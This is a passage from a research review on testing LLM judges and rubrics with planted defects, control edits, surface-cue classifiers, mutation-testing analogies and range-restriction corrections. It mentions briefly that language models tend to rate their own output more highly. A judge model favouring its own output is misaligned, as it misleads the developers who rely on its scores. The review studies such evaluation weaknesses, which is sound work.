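Some of the paper's claims go beyond its results. Chen and colleagues state that they tested four domains, but they report no separate results for each, and their instructions for writing edits mention only scientific sentences. They also claim in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body lists that experiment as not yet done.

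### Had nobody measured sensitivity before?

Every planted-defect study that reports a detection rate measures something close to $R$. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong in general when they write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges had never measured it. Some earlier studies had measured both sensitivity and stability. Two years before Chen and colleagues, Doddapaneni and colleagues found the same pattern of high stability and low sensitivity. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo a rubric for a named quality, it kept its score on 97 percent of control edits and changed it on only 14 to 63 percent of damaged answers, depending on the type of task.

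The idea was applied even earlier to automatic metrics, the formulas and small models that score text without a rubric. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested 25 metrics with 34 kinds of edit. Most edits damaged one quality. For example, changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" damaged factual correctness. Other edits, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty", should not have changed the score. Sai and colleagues also asked people how much they would change the score for each edit. Chen and colleagues cite neither study.

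Their method does improve on the earlier work in some ways. The annotators did not know which sentence had been edited, the edits were small, and the cut-offs made all the judges similarly strict. In the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, one judge could have detected more defects than another just by being stricter.

### Surface cues in public label sets

Researchers often check judges against public sets of responses already labeled for quality. Chen and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could predict the labels in five such sets from surface features alone. One classifier used only a response's length. Another used ten simple measures, including punctuation counts and the rates of digits and hedging words, and a third used strings of three to five characters. None of them used the prompt. The table shows the best result for each set, with kappa correcting for chance.

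| Label set | Kappa, single responses | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.068 | – | – |
| MT-Bench | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |

Surface features reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in four datasets. The abstract gives this range for five, but one of them, HelpSteer2, has no pairs. Guessing would be right half the time, so the features do predict the labels, but not strongly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strings of characters also carry some meaning, so the classifiers may have learned a little about content.

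Chen and colleagues conclude that checking single responses can miss cues that show up in pairs. They base this on comparing a kappa of 0.30 with an accuracy of 67.4 percent, which are on different scales. The kappas for pairs are not consistently higher than those for single responses, and they are lower for RewardBench and RM-Bench.

RewardBench shows how a control for length can go wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, it required preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring long answers. In the released set, the preferred response is longer in 40.3 percent of pairs, so the rule cannot have applied to every pair. A program that always picks the shorter response is right about 60 percent of the time, which means the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it. Chen and colleagues say the cue is as strong as before,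 but they give no figure for RewardBench without the control.

RM-Bench comes closest to removing such cues. It includes every response in three styles, so that style varies separately from correctness. MT-Bench is harder to interpret because its labels are human votes. Voters may have preferred longer answers because of their length or because those answers were better, and the classifier results are consistent with both explanations.

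Sets of degraded answers are more prone to this problem than sets of human votes, because their labels are based on which version the tester edited, and editing can leave traces. When Chen and colleagues ran the same classifiers on a set labeled only by how each response was produced, the classifiers were right on 99.6 percent of pairs.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge's verdicts may also depend too much on the wording of the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests this with a classifier that reads a criterion but no answer. The researchers trained it on verdicts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had applied physician-written criteria from HealthBench to answers by four other models. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, was 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, for two of the four models, always predicting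 the most common verdict would have been right more often than the classifier.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The researchers concede that this could explain their result. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would show how much of the predictability comes from the criteria themselves, but the researchers don't report doing this.

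The researchers also tested the judge, Qwen, more directly by planting defects. Mistral 7B wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Qwen passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7 percent of pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8 percent and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Mistral's answers may account for some of these failures, since it is an older and fairly weak model, although the researchers inspected the answers by hand.

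This result also shows a weakness in $R$, which Chen and colleagues define so that any change of verdict counts. Qwen's verdicts differed in 56 percent of pairs, so its $R$ would be 0.56, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's in the other study. But in almost a third of the pairs with different verdicts, the worse answer got the better one. $R$ would be a better measure if it counted a change only when the worse answer got the worse verdict.

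In a further test, the researchers kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. They expected the verdict to reverse too, but it did for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of Llama's. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". For Gemma, 82.4 percent of the answers failed both versions.

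A judge whose verdicts depend on a criterion's wording can look good when compared with human labels, because people also pass answers on easy criteria and fail them on hard ones. The wording can't make the judge pass a test with degraded answers if the tester also scores each one's base output on the same criteria. Both are scored with the same wording, so it can't explain a difference in their verdicts.

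### Control edits that match the side effect

The most direct remedy is to pair every planted defect with a control edit that has the same side effect. The control for an omission is a harmless cut of the same length, and the control for an added false sentence is a true, harmless sentence in the same place. Subtracting the score drop after the control from the drop after the defect gives a better estimate of how the judge reacts to the defect itself. In the invented example, this difference is 3 for the judge that checks for the warning and 0 for the one that prefers long answers.

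A control edit can rule out only the features it matches. Two deletions of equal length may still differ in fluency, and a judge might also react to a missing bullet point or an abrupt ending.

### Rewriting the base output too

When a language model plants the defect, it may also correct other parts of the answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. In one experiment, the researchers added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, despite instructions to change nothing else. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and someone who simply compared the two scores would have attributed the increase to the new first letter.

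Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original first letter, and compare the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling. The second rewrite of that review also scored −5.6, so the first letter made no difference, as expected. Across the experiment, the estimate from a single rewrite got worse as spelling mistakes increased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

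Applied to a planted defect, the method would have a model put an error into the base output $b$ and then correct it. If $E$ stands for adding the error, $C$ for correcting it and $s$ for the score, the estimated effect of the defect is

$$s\big(C(E(b))\big) - s\big(E(b)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score separately from the feature under study. Corrected spelling probably satisfies the first assumption, since GPT-4o corrects spelling whatever else it changes. Length often violates it, because removing a warning shortens an answer and restoring the warning lengthens it, so the two versions still differ in length. The second assumption fails if, for instance, awkward wording distracts the judge from a wrong dose.

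The model also has to restore the missing content, which it may not be able to do without seeing the base output. A simpler version is to have the same model rephrase the base output without changing its meaning, then compare the degraded output with the rephrased one. This removes differences in writing style between the model and the original author, but someone still has to check that the rephrased output is as good as the base output.

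### A classifier that sees only the surface

Testers can also run Chen and colleagues' classifiers on their own answer pairs before using those pairs to test a rubric. If a program that counts words and punctuation can pick out the degraded answer 90 percent of the time, a judge that does so 92 percent of the time is very weak evidence that the rubric works. The judge's result would be much stronger evidence if the program were right 52 percent of the time.

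All versions of an answer must go into the same portion of the data, either training or test, because the classifier could otherwise recognise the answer instead of the cue. The tester should also vary the defects. If every degraded answer contains "8,000 mg", a classifier that reads strings of characters will learn that figure, which is the defect itself rather than a side effect of the degradation.

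Even when the classifier does well, the judge may not have used the same cues. A simple classifier can also miss differences in tone that a language model picks up, so a poor result doesn't prove that there are no cues. The check is best at finding crude problems such as the one in HaluEval, and it costs almost nothing to run.

### Separate models for writing and judging

If the same model writes the defects and judges them, the test is partly circular, because the model will plant the kinds of flaw it can detect and leave out the others. Murugadoss and colleagues also cite evidence that language models rate their own output more highly, so a judge could mark down an answer because another model had edited it.

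The model that checks the defects can cause a similar problem. Suppose half the defects are obvious and half are subtle, and a judge catches 80 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Its true detection rate is 50 percent. If the checker keeps 90 percent of the obvious defects and only 10 percent of the subtle ones, the measured rate will be 74 percent.

Chen and colleagues had this problem in an early version of their study, which kept an edit only if a model judged that it made the claim broader. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time identifying the change but judging that it didn't matter. In a larger batch, the model detected 24.1 percent of 957 scope edits and 8.8 percent of 794 strength edits. Keeping only those would have left 301 of 1,751 edits. People had not reviewed that batch, but they confirmed 85 percent of the edits they did review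 in another set, so most of the discarded edits would probably have been real.

Using a judge from a different family reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Models from different companies often share gaps in knowledge, as the strong judges tested by Hossain and colleagues did. If none of the models has learned that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, none will plant that omission as a defect, keep it or detect it. So someone with medical knowledge has to choose some of the defects and confirm them.

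## Do planted defects stand in for the mistakes models really make?

Even if a doctor chooses and confirms every planted defect, the defects may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. This is acceptable if an instrument's results on planted defects predict its results on natural mistakes. For example, an answer that gives a daily paracetamol limit of 8,000 mg is a useful test case even if no chatbot has ever given that figure, as long as instruments that miss it also miss the dosing errors that chatbots do make.

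A developer choosing between two rubrics only needs to know that the one that catches more planted defects will also catch more natural mistakes. But a hospital that wants to know how many dangerous answers will get through needs the detection rates themselves to match, so a rubric that catches 90 percent of planted defects has to catch about 90 percent of natural mistakes.

Suppose mistakes of type $t$ make up a share $\pi_t$ of natural mistakes, and the instrument catches a share $d_t$ of them. Its overall detection rate on natural mistakes is then

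$$D = \sum_t \pi_t\, d_t$$

Results from a planted set can be wrong because the set contains defect types in different proportions from natural mistakes. A tester who knows how common each type is among natural mistakes can correct for this by reweighting the results. But planted defects of one type may also be easier or harder to catch than natural mistakes of the same type, and reweighting doesn't correct for that difference.

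### Does planted damage rank metrics as people do?

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* tests whether a ranking based on planted defects also holds for real outputs, although it ranks automatic metrics, not rubrics. These metrics score a text by comparing it with a reference text, such as a professional translation. A language model rewrites each reference text at six damage levels, from 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to 5 (a severe hallucination). Each metric scores the rewritten texts, and the researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely its scores follow the damage levels. They then measure how closely the same metric's scores follow human ratings of real system outputs.

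Every metric now has two correlations, and the meta-correlation is the rank correlation between the two lists. The four metrics below are invented.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Rank | Correlation with planted damage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

With $k$ metrics and no ties, the meta-correlation is

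$$MC = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of metric $i$. Only A and B change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $MC = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. All four metrics follow the planted damage more closely than they follow human ratings, but the meta-correlation ignores this because it compares only the order. A high value therefore helps the developer more than the hospital.

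The study used three open models to write the damaged texts, each with and without examples in its instructions. This gives six results for each task.

| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about local knowledge, Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Questions about local knowledge, Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Questions about local knowledge, Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Reading comprehension, English | 0.21 | 0.87 |
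| News summaries, English | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Translation, English to Hausa | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |

On the Czech and Slovak questions, the ranking of metrics based on planted damage was similar to the ranking based on human judgments. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but the researchers tried this only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well.

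The results for summaries are more worrying. The meta-correlation was 0.04 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the damaged summaries and 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B did. Both models had examples in their instructions. A tester could not have known which model to trust without human ratings. Always choosing Qwen would not have worked, because it also produced the lowest result for Hausa. The researchers accept that a new task may need some human ratings to check the method, which reduces the saving.

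They attribute the low English-Czech values to the translation systems, which are all good and therefore hard to rank. If so, the method would also struggle with answers from today's strongest models. But they also write that quality varies more in Icelandic and Hausa. That should have raised the values for those two languages, yet the values are about as low, so the cause is still unclear.

The high Czech-Ukrainian values are partly an artefact. ROUGE, a family of metrics that count shared words, discards Cyrillic letters by default, so it failed on Ukrainian text. Metrics that fail completely are easy to rank last, so including them can inflate the meta-correlation. Suppose four working metrics rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by human judgement and 2, 4, 1, 3 by planted damage, which gives a meta-correlation of 0. Adding four broken metrics that come last in both rankings, in the same order, raises it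 to 0.88, even though agreement on the working metrics is unchanged.

A milder version of this problem limits what the study implies for rubrics. Its metrics range from crude word counts to trained models, while a developer usually compares rubrics of more similar quality, which are harder to rank. The metrics also had a reference text to compare with, which most judges lack. Researchers could test rubrics in the same way by ranking a dozen combinations of rubric and judge on how well they separate base outputs from degraded ones, then comparing that ranking with one based on how well they agree with experts about ordinary outputs.

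### Generated mistakes are tidier than real ones

Planted mistakes can look more plausible than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write the faulty programs that beginners might submit. Each program had to compile and contain exactly one logical error. Two of the researchers rated the plausibility of the mistakes in 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by real students, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the generated mistakes averaged 4.27 and the students' mistakes averaged 3.78.

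They also took 83.7 percent of the generated programs for students' work. This figure is hard to interpret because the study does not report how often they correctly attributed the students' own programs to students. Someone who attributed every program to a student would also have taken 100 percent of the generated ones for students' work.

The types of mistake differed more clearly.

| Type of mistake | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
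|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or an edge case missed | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Task misunderstood | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Built-in method misused | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope, data type or endless loop | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The "other" group includes programs with several mistakes and programs whose whole approach was wrong. These programs lowered the scores of the real mistakes because the plausibility scale gives higher scores to a single, recognisable misconception. Keramati and colleagues had asked for one mistake per program, which partly explains why the mistakes they got were tidier than the real ones. People who plant defects in answers usually give the same instruction.

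A narrow range of mistakes can distort a detection rate. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of the first two types in the table and 40 percent of everything else. It would catch 74 percent of Claude's mistakes but 59 percent of the students'. Reweighting would help with the named types, but more than a quarter of the students' mistakes fit none of them, so a tester would not know what to plant.

This study doesn't show how planted defects differ from models' own mistakes, because the models were imitating students. It does suggest that the differences between imitated and real mistakes grow with difficulty, since the generated programs were less similar to real student programs on the problems that drew the most student submissions.

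### The same errors can be harder to notice

Planted errors can match natural ones almost exactly and still be easier to notice. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to solve multiplication problems and four-by-four sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they planted one to four errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then by the correct step. They hoped the models would learn to correct themselves, but in most cases accuracy improved little or not at all.

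They then measured how often the trained models detected an error. The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The planted multiplication errors were not obviously unrealistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and ran their error-planting program 10,000 times at the step where each one occurred. The program reproduced 95 to 99 percent of the errors at least once. This test is lenient, because even an error that the program makes once in 2,000 tries would almost certainly turn up. Under a stricter test, which required the program to reproduce the exact error in more than 15 percent of runs, it matched 70 percent of Qwen's errors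 and 30 percent of Gemma's. Qwen also lost less than Gemma, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. Wu and colleagues report no such check for sudoku, so its fall, the steepest in the table, may partly reflect a poorer match between planted and natural errors.

Wu and colleagues think context explains the difference. A model's natural errors occur at steps it tends to get wrong, so it is unlikely to flag them when given the same steps again. The planted errors fell on random steps, many of which the model would have solved correctly. More elaborate ways of choosing the steps did not help.

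This result applies only partly to evaluation. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each checked work much like its own after training on planted errors. A judge usually reads another model's work without such training, so its detection rate may fall much less. The result is most relevant when the judge and the model that wrote the answer are closely related and tend to share errors. Similarly, a rubric repaired with planted defects may work best on planted defects.

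### Mistakes in clinical runs that nobody edited

Ghafouri, who used planted faults to test judges of hospital agents, also looked for mistakes in the agents' original runs. The benchmark's grader had accepted 587 of these 1,260 runs. A rule-based checker flagged 9 of the 587, each because the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

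These nine runs are modest evidence for planting defects. The grader had accepted every run from which Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check, so the planted defects correctly showed what kind of natural mistake it would accept. The match was not exact, because the agents in the planted runs placed an order without the check, while those in the natural runs placed no order. The checker can find only mistakes its rules cover, so the grader may also have accepted other kinds.

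A quarter of the 1,260 runs broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and orders that the agent claimed to have placed but had not. All three resemble faults that Ghafouri planted. But the planted faults did not occur in their natural proportions, and the study reports no judge verdicts on the natural mistakes, so it is unclear whether the judges would catch natural mistakes as often as planted ones.

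Mistakes that the grader misses are also slow to collect. At a rate of 9 in 587, finding 100 would take about 6,500 accepted runs.

### Poor summaries that nobody planted

Some research tests judges on naturally occurring poor texts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used news summaries written by older, specialised systems. People who had developed summarisation systems rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as poor. They then checked whether GPT-4 and crowd workers identified the same summaries as poor. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their published figures.

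| Quality | Summaries rated poor | GPT-4: detected | GPT-4: false alarms | Crowd: detected | Crowd: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 48% | 9% | 22% | 18% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 71% | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Fluency | 7% | 43% | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Relevance | 21% | 69% | 24% | 17% | 14% |

The crowd workers flagged poor summaries about as often as acceptable ones, so their flags gave almost no information about quality. GPT-4 did much better, but it missed more than half of the summaries with poor coherence or fluency.

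The study can't show that natural failures are harder to detect than planted ones, because it includes no planted defects for comparison. The cut-off also makes the task difficult in a different way, since a summary rated 3 may be only mediocre, and giving it a 4 is a smaller error than missing a planted falsehood. The developers' ratings were sometimes doubtful too, as they rated some summaries as fluent despite spelling mistakes that the models flagged.

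Planted tests look better when results are compared across qualities. GPT-4 was best at spotting summaries that contradicted the article and worse at spotting incoherent ones. On planted defects, its successor GPT-4 Turbo was likewise better at noticing false statements than events out of order. The texts and prompts differ, and both models are long out of date, but we would expect this similarity if planted defects correctly showed which kinds of mistake a judge tends to miss.

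Some natural failures may be impossible to plant with a single edit. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) reports that capable reasoning models do not reliably identify "slop", a popular name for low-quality AI writing. People judge slop by qualities such as coherence and relevance, which can be poor throughout a text even if no single sentence is wrong.

### What software engineers found

Software engineers, whose mutation testing was the model for Mubric, have faced the same question since at least the 1990s. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that bugs planted by a program resemble real ones, while bugs that people plant by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. All the real bugs in their study came from one program of about 6,000 lines. Two other researchers repeated the study with a different tool and found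 that, for that program, catching planted bugs correlated only weakly with catching real ones.

In a later and much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If planted bugs are a good substitute for real ones, the tests with that addition should also catch more planted bugs.

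This happened for 73 percent of the real bugs. For another 9 percent, better rules for planting bugs would probably have helped. For the remaining 17 or 18 percent, Just and colleagues saw no obvious way to plant anything equivalent. Most of these bugs were wrong algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. They resemble the student programs whose whole approach was wrong. The equivalent in a chatbot's answer might be advice based on a misunderstanding of the question.

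The 73 percent figure somewhat overstates how well planted bugs stand in for real ones, because a new test often runs code that no earlier test reached and will catch planted bugs there whether or not they resemble the real one. Among new tests that reached no new code, 59 percent caught additional planted bugs.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically and checked whether the sets that caught a real bug scored higher on planted bugs than the sets that missed it. When they counted only planted bugs in code that both sets ran, the probability that the successful set scored higher (the AUC) averaged 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program, where 0.5 would be chance. Planted bugs were useful for comparing tests, but the worse set still often scored higher.

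Planted bugs can be more realistic if they are based on real ones. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) present SMART, a system that shows a language model similar examples from a collection of 130,000 real bugs. They also trained the model on planted bugs known to behave like real ones. SMART scored 92.6 percent on a measure of whether the tests that reveal a real bug also catch the planted ones, compared with 57.9 and 32.0 percent for two earlier methods.

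A stricter measure gave a much lower result. If the planted bug makes a set of tests $F_p$ fail and the real bug makes a set $F_r$ fail, their similarity is

$$\frac{|F_p \cap F_r|}{\sqrt{|F_p|\,|F_r|}}$$

If the planted bug breaks nine tests, the real one breaks four, and three of those tests are broken by both, the similarity is $3/\sqrt{36} = 0.5$. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the earlier methods. A tester could use the same formula for rubrics by counting failed criteria instead of failed tests. A planted defect that makes an answer fail exactly the same criteria as a natural mistake would have a similarity of 1.

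*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares planted and natural bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The OpenAI team trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and asked them to check that an existing model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers that earlier raters had marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to notice, which agrees with what Andrews and colleagues found for bugs planted by hand. Testers therefore can't assume that planted defects are easier to notice than natural ones.

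Contractors preferred reviews by models to reviews by people more than 80 percent of the time for inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time for natural ones. The ranking was the same for both kinds of bug, but the models' advantage was smaller for natural bugs. Training may explain some of the difference, because CriticGPT had learned mostly from inserted bugs. The natural bugs were also a biased sample because, as McAleese and colleagues point out, a person had already caught every one of them.

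### Keeping a few natural failures for a final check

A tester can check how well planted defects predict natural mistakes by setting aside a small collection of natural failures. Experts build the collection by reading a random sample of ordinary outputs, without seeing the instrument's scores, and recording the mistakes that matter. User complaints are a cheaper source, but they have the same bias as OpenAI's natural bugs, because users report only what they notice. Reading only the outputs that the instrument flagged would not work, because that would leave out the outputs whose mistakes it missed.

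An expert then corrects each mistake with the smallest possible edit. Just and colleagues did something similar when they separated each bug fix from the other changes developers had made at the same time. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who has just taken a cold remedy containing paracetamol to take a full dose of paracetamol as well. The expert changes that advice and leaves the rest of the answer alone. The original and corrected answers form a pair like any other in this kind of test, except that the model made the mistake without being asked to and a person produced the better version. Testers can also use the corrected answers to measure a false alarm rate, provided the expert has checked them for other mistakes.

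Thirty natural mistakes are enough to reveal a large gap between how often an instrument catches planted defects and how often it catches natural mistakes. If it catches 85 percent of planted defects but only 18 of 30 natural mistakes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the natural rate runs from about 42 to 75 percent, so the planted rate overstates how well the instrument catches natural mistakes. If it catches 24 of the 30, the interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent, which includes 85 percent but also much lower rates. If one output in twenty contains a serious mistake, finding 30 requires reading about 600 outputs.

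If the two rates differ, the tester can compare them within each of the most common types of mistake. If they match within each type, the planted set has the wrong mix of types, and reweighting it by the frequencies in the random sample will correct the overall rate. If they differ within a type, the tester should plant new defects modelled on the natural mistakes that the instrument missed, then check the new set against a fresh sample.

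## Does telling bad from good show that a rubric can tell good from better?

Developers who compare leading models usually have to choose between two sound answers. Asked for a dose of paracetamol, for example, both models usually give the right one, and one answer is only slightly more helpful. A rubric can be good at detecting planted defects, even ones that closely resemble natural mistakes, and still be poor at identifying the better of two sound answers.

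In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow many instructions over a conversation, three judges scored the same responses from 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by only 1.8 points, while the most lenient judge's scores averaged 7.0 points above the strictest judge's. That gap would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every model, but it was 8.7 points for responses from Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the most lenient judge. The extra 1.7 points are about as large as the difference between the two Sonnets.

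Older scoring methods had a similar limitation. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text evaluation, describes a 2017 finding that metrics based on shared words could identify poor systems but did not separate medium from high quality well.

### Why a correlation falls in a narrow range

Suppose a rubric's scores correlate at $r = 0.8$ with the true quality of answers that range from dangerous to excellent. The answers of competing models vary much less in quality. If $u$ is the standard deviation of quality in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group, the correlation in the narrow group is

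$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

For $u = 0.4$, this gives $0.32/0.68 = 0.47$. Psychologists call the effect range restriction. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the inverse formula, which estimates the correlation over the wide range from the correlation over the narrow one.

The correlation falls even though the rubric is the same. In the wide group, quality accounts for $r^2$, or 64 percent, of the variation in scores, and everything else, such as the judge's inconsistency, accounts for 36 percent. Narrowing the range of quality shrinks the first part to $0.64 \times 0.4^2 = 0.10$ and leaves the second at 0.36. Quality then accounts for only $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.36)$, or 22 percent, of the variation, so the correlation is $\sqrt{0.22} = 0.47$.

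The formula works fairly well on real data. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the standard deviation of SAT scores was 0.51 times that of the whole group. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for these people, and the actual correlation was 0.43.

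Adding very bad answers to a sample has the opposite effect. Suppose the quality of competing models' answers has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a rubric's scores correlate with quality at only 0.30. A tester adds an equal number of degraded answers, which vary just as much but are 20 points worse on average. The standard deviation of quality rises to 10.8 and the correlation rises to 0.65, even though the rubric is no better than before at ranking the original answers.

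The formula assumes that scores rise linearly with quality and have the same scatter at every level of quality. Rubrics often break these assumptions at the top of the scale, where many answers get full marks. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a language model judge with 16 human experts. Their scores for the quality of justifications had a rank correlation of 0.915, but the correlation for actionability was not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to near-perfect actionability scores from both the judge and the experts, which left little to rank. That is plausible, but a judge that could not assess actionability might have produced the same result.

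How a tester selects the good answers can also distort the correlation. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two measures with a correlation of 0.50. Keeping only the top half of cases on one measure reduced the correlation to 0.33. Keeping the top half on the sum of both reduced it to 0.05, because a case with a low value on one measure needed a high value on the other to be kept. The usual correction would have raised this only to 0.07. A developer who shortlists answers by adding rubric scores to expert ratings, then checks whether the two agree on the shortlist, could therefore badly underestimate the rubric.

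A more basic problem is that different criteria may matter in the narrow range of good answers. Suppose two paracetamol answers give the right dose, limit and warning in plain language, and one also asks whether the reader has liver disease, which can make the usual dose unsafe. Both get 10 points because the rubric has no criterion for asking about liver disease. If good answers differed only in ways the rubric doesn't score, its correlation with quality among them would be zero, not 0.47.

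### The same problem in medical testing

A diagnostic test looks more accurate when researchers try it on clearly ill patients and healthy people than when doctors use it on people they only suspect of being ill. *The architecture of diagnostic research* (2002) gives the example of BNP, a hormone that researchers hoped would reveal a weakened left side of the heart. At a British hospital, levels of a BNP precursor in patients and healthy people did not overlap. Other researchers then measured BNP in 126 people with suspected heart failure, about a third of whom had the weakness. The test looked much less promising in this group, and the researchers concluded that routine use was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

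*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the easier comparison as one between "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a 1999 analysis of 184 studies in which this design roughly tripled a test's apparent performance, measured by the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people). A tripled ratio can correspond to a fairly small gain in accuracy. A test that is right for 80 percent of both groups has a ratio of 16, and one that is right for 87.4 percent of both has a ratio of 48.

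In a 2006 re-estimate, comparing severe cases with healthy people multiplied the ratio by 4.9, but only 5 of the 487 studies had made that comparison, so the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The overestimate was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol dependence.

Newer results also vary from test to test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pooled studies of two antibody tests. Studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately found that the IgM test detected 93 percent of infections, compared with 83 percent in the other studies. For the IgG test, the figures were 95 and 94 percent. So a tester can't simply subtract a standard amount from a rubric's results on very bad answers.

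Pooling the two kinds of study can carry the overestimate into the combined result. In *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses*, Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012) found that meta-analyses that mixed designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those limited to realistic groups of patients. Averaging a rubric's results over planted defects and ordinary outputs could likewise overstate its accuracy.

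A sign of illness can also lose its value because doctors have already used it to select patients. *The architecture of diagnostic research* describes data on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. Among patients without appendicitis, tenderness in the lower right abdomen was absent in 89 percent of those in primary care but in only 16 percent of those on surgical wards. Doctors tended to send patients with the tenderness to hospital, so it no longer helped surgeons tell which patients had appendicitis. Similarly, once developers have trained every leading model to warn about cold remedies, a criterion for that warning can't help anyone choose between the models, though it would still detect a model that stopped giving it.

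### Interventional transfer

Skalnes and colleagues tested whether rubrics written by language models respond to improvements as well as to damage. Their method, interventional transfer, edits an answer so that it passes or fails every criterion of one rubric, then measures the change on a second rubric. If the answer meets $p_0$ of the second rubric's $m$ criteria before the edit and $p_1$ after it, the two measures are

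$$Q^{+} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{m - p_0}, \qquad Q^{-} = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0}$$

$Q^{+}$ is the share of the possible gain that carries over to the second rubric when edits improve the answer under the first. $Q^{-}$ is the share of the possible loss that carries over when edits damage the answer.

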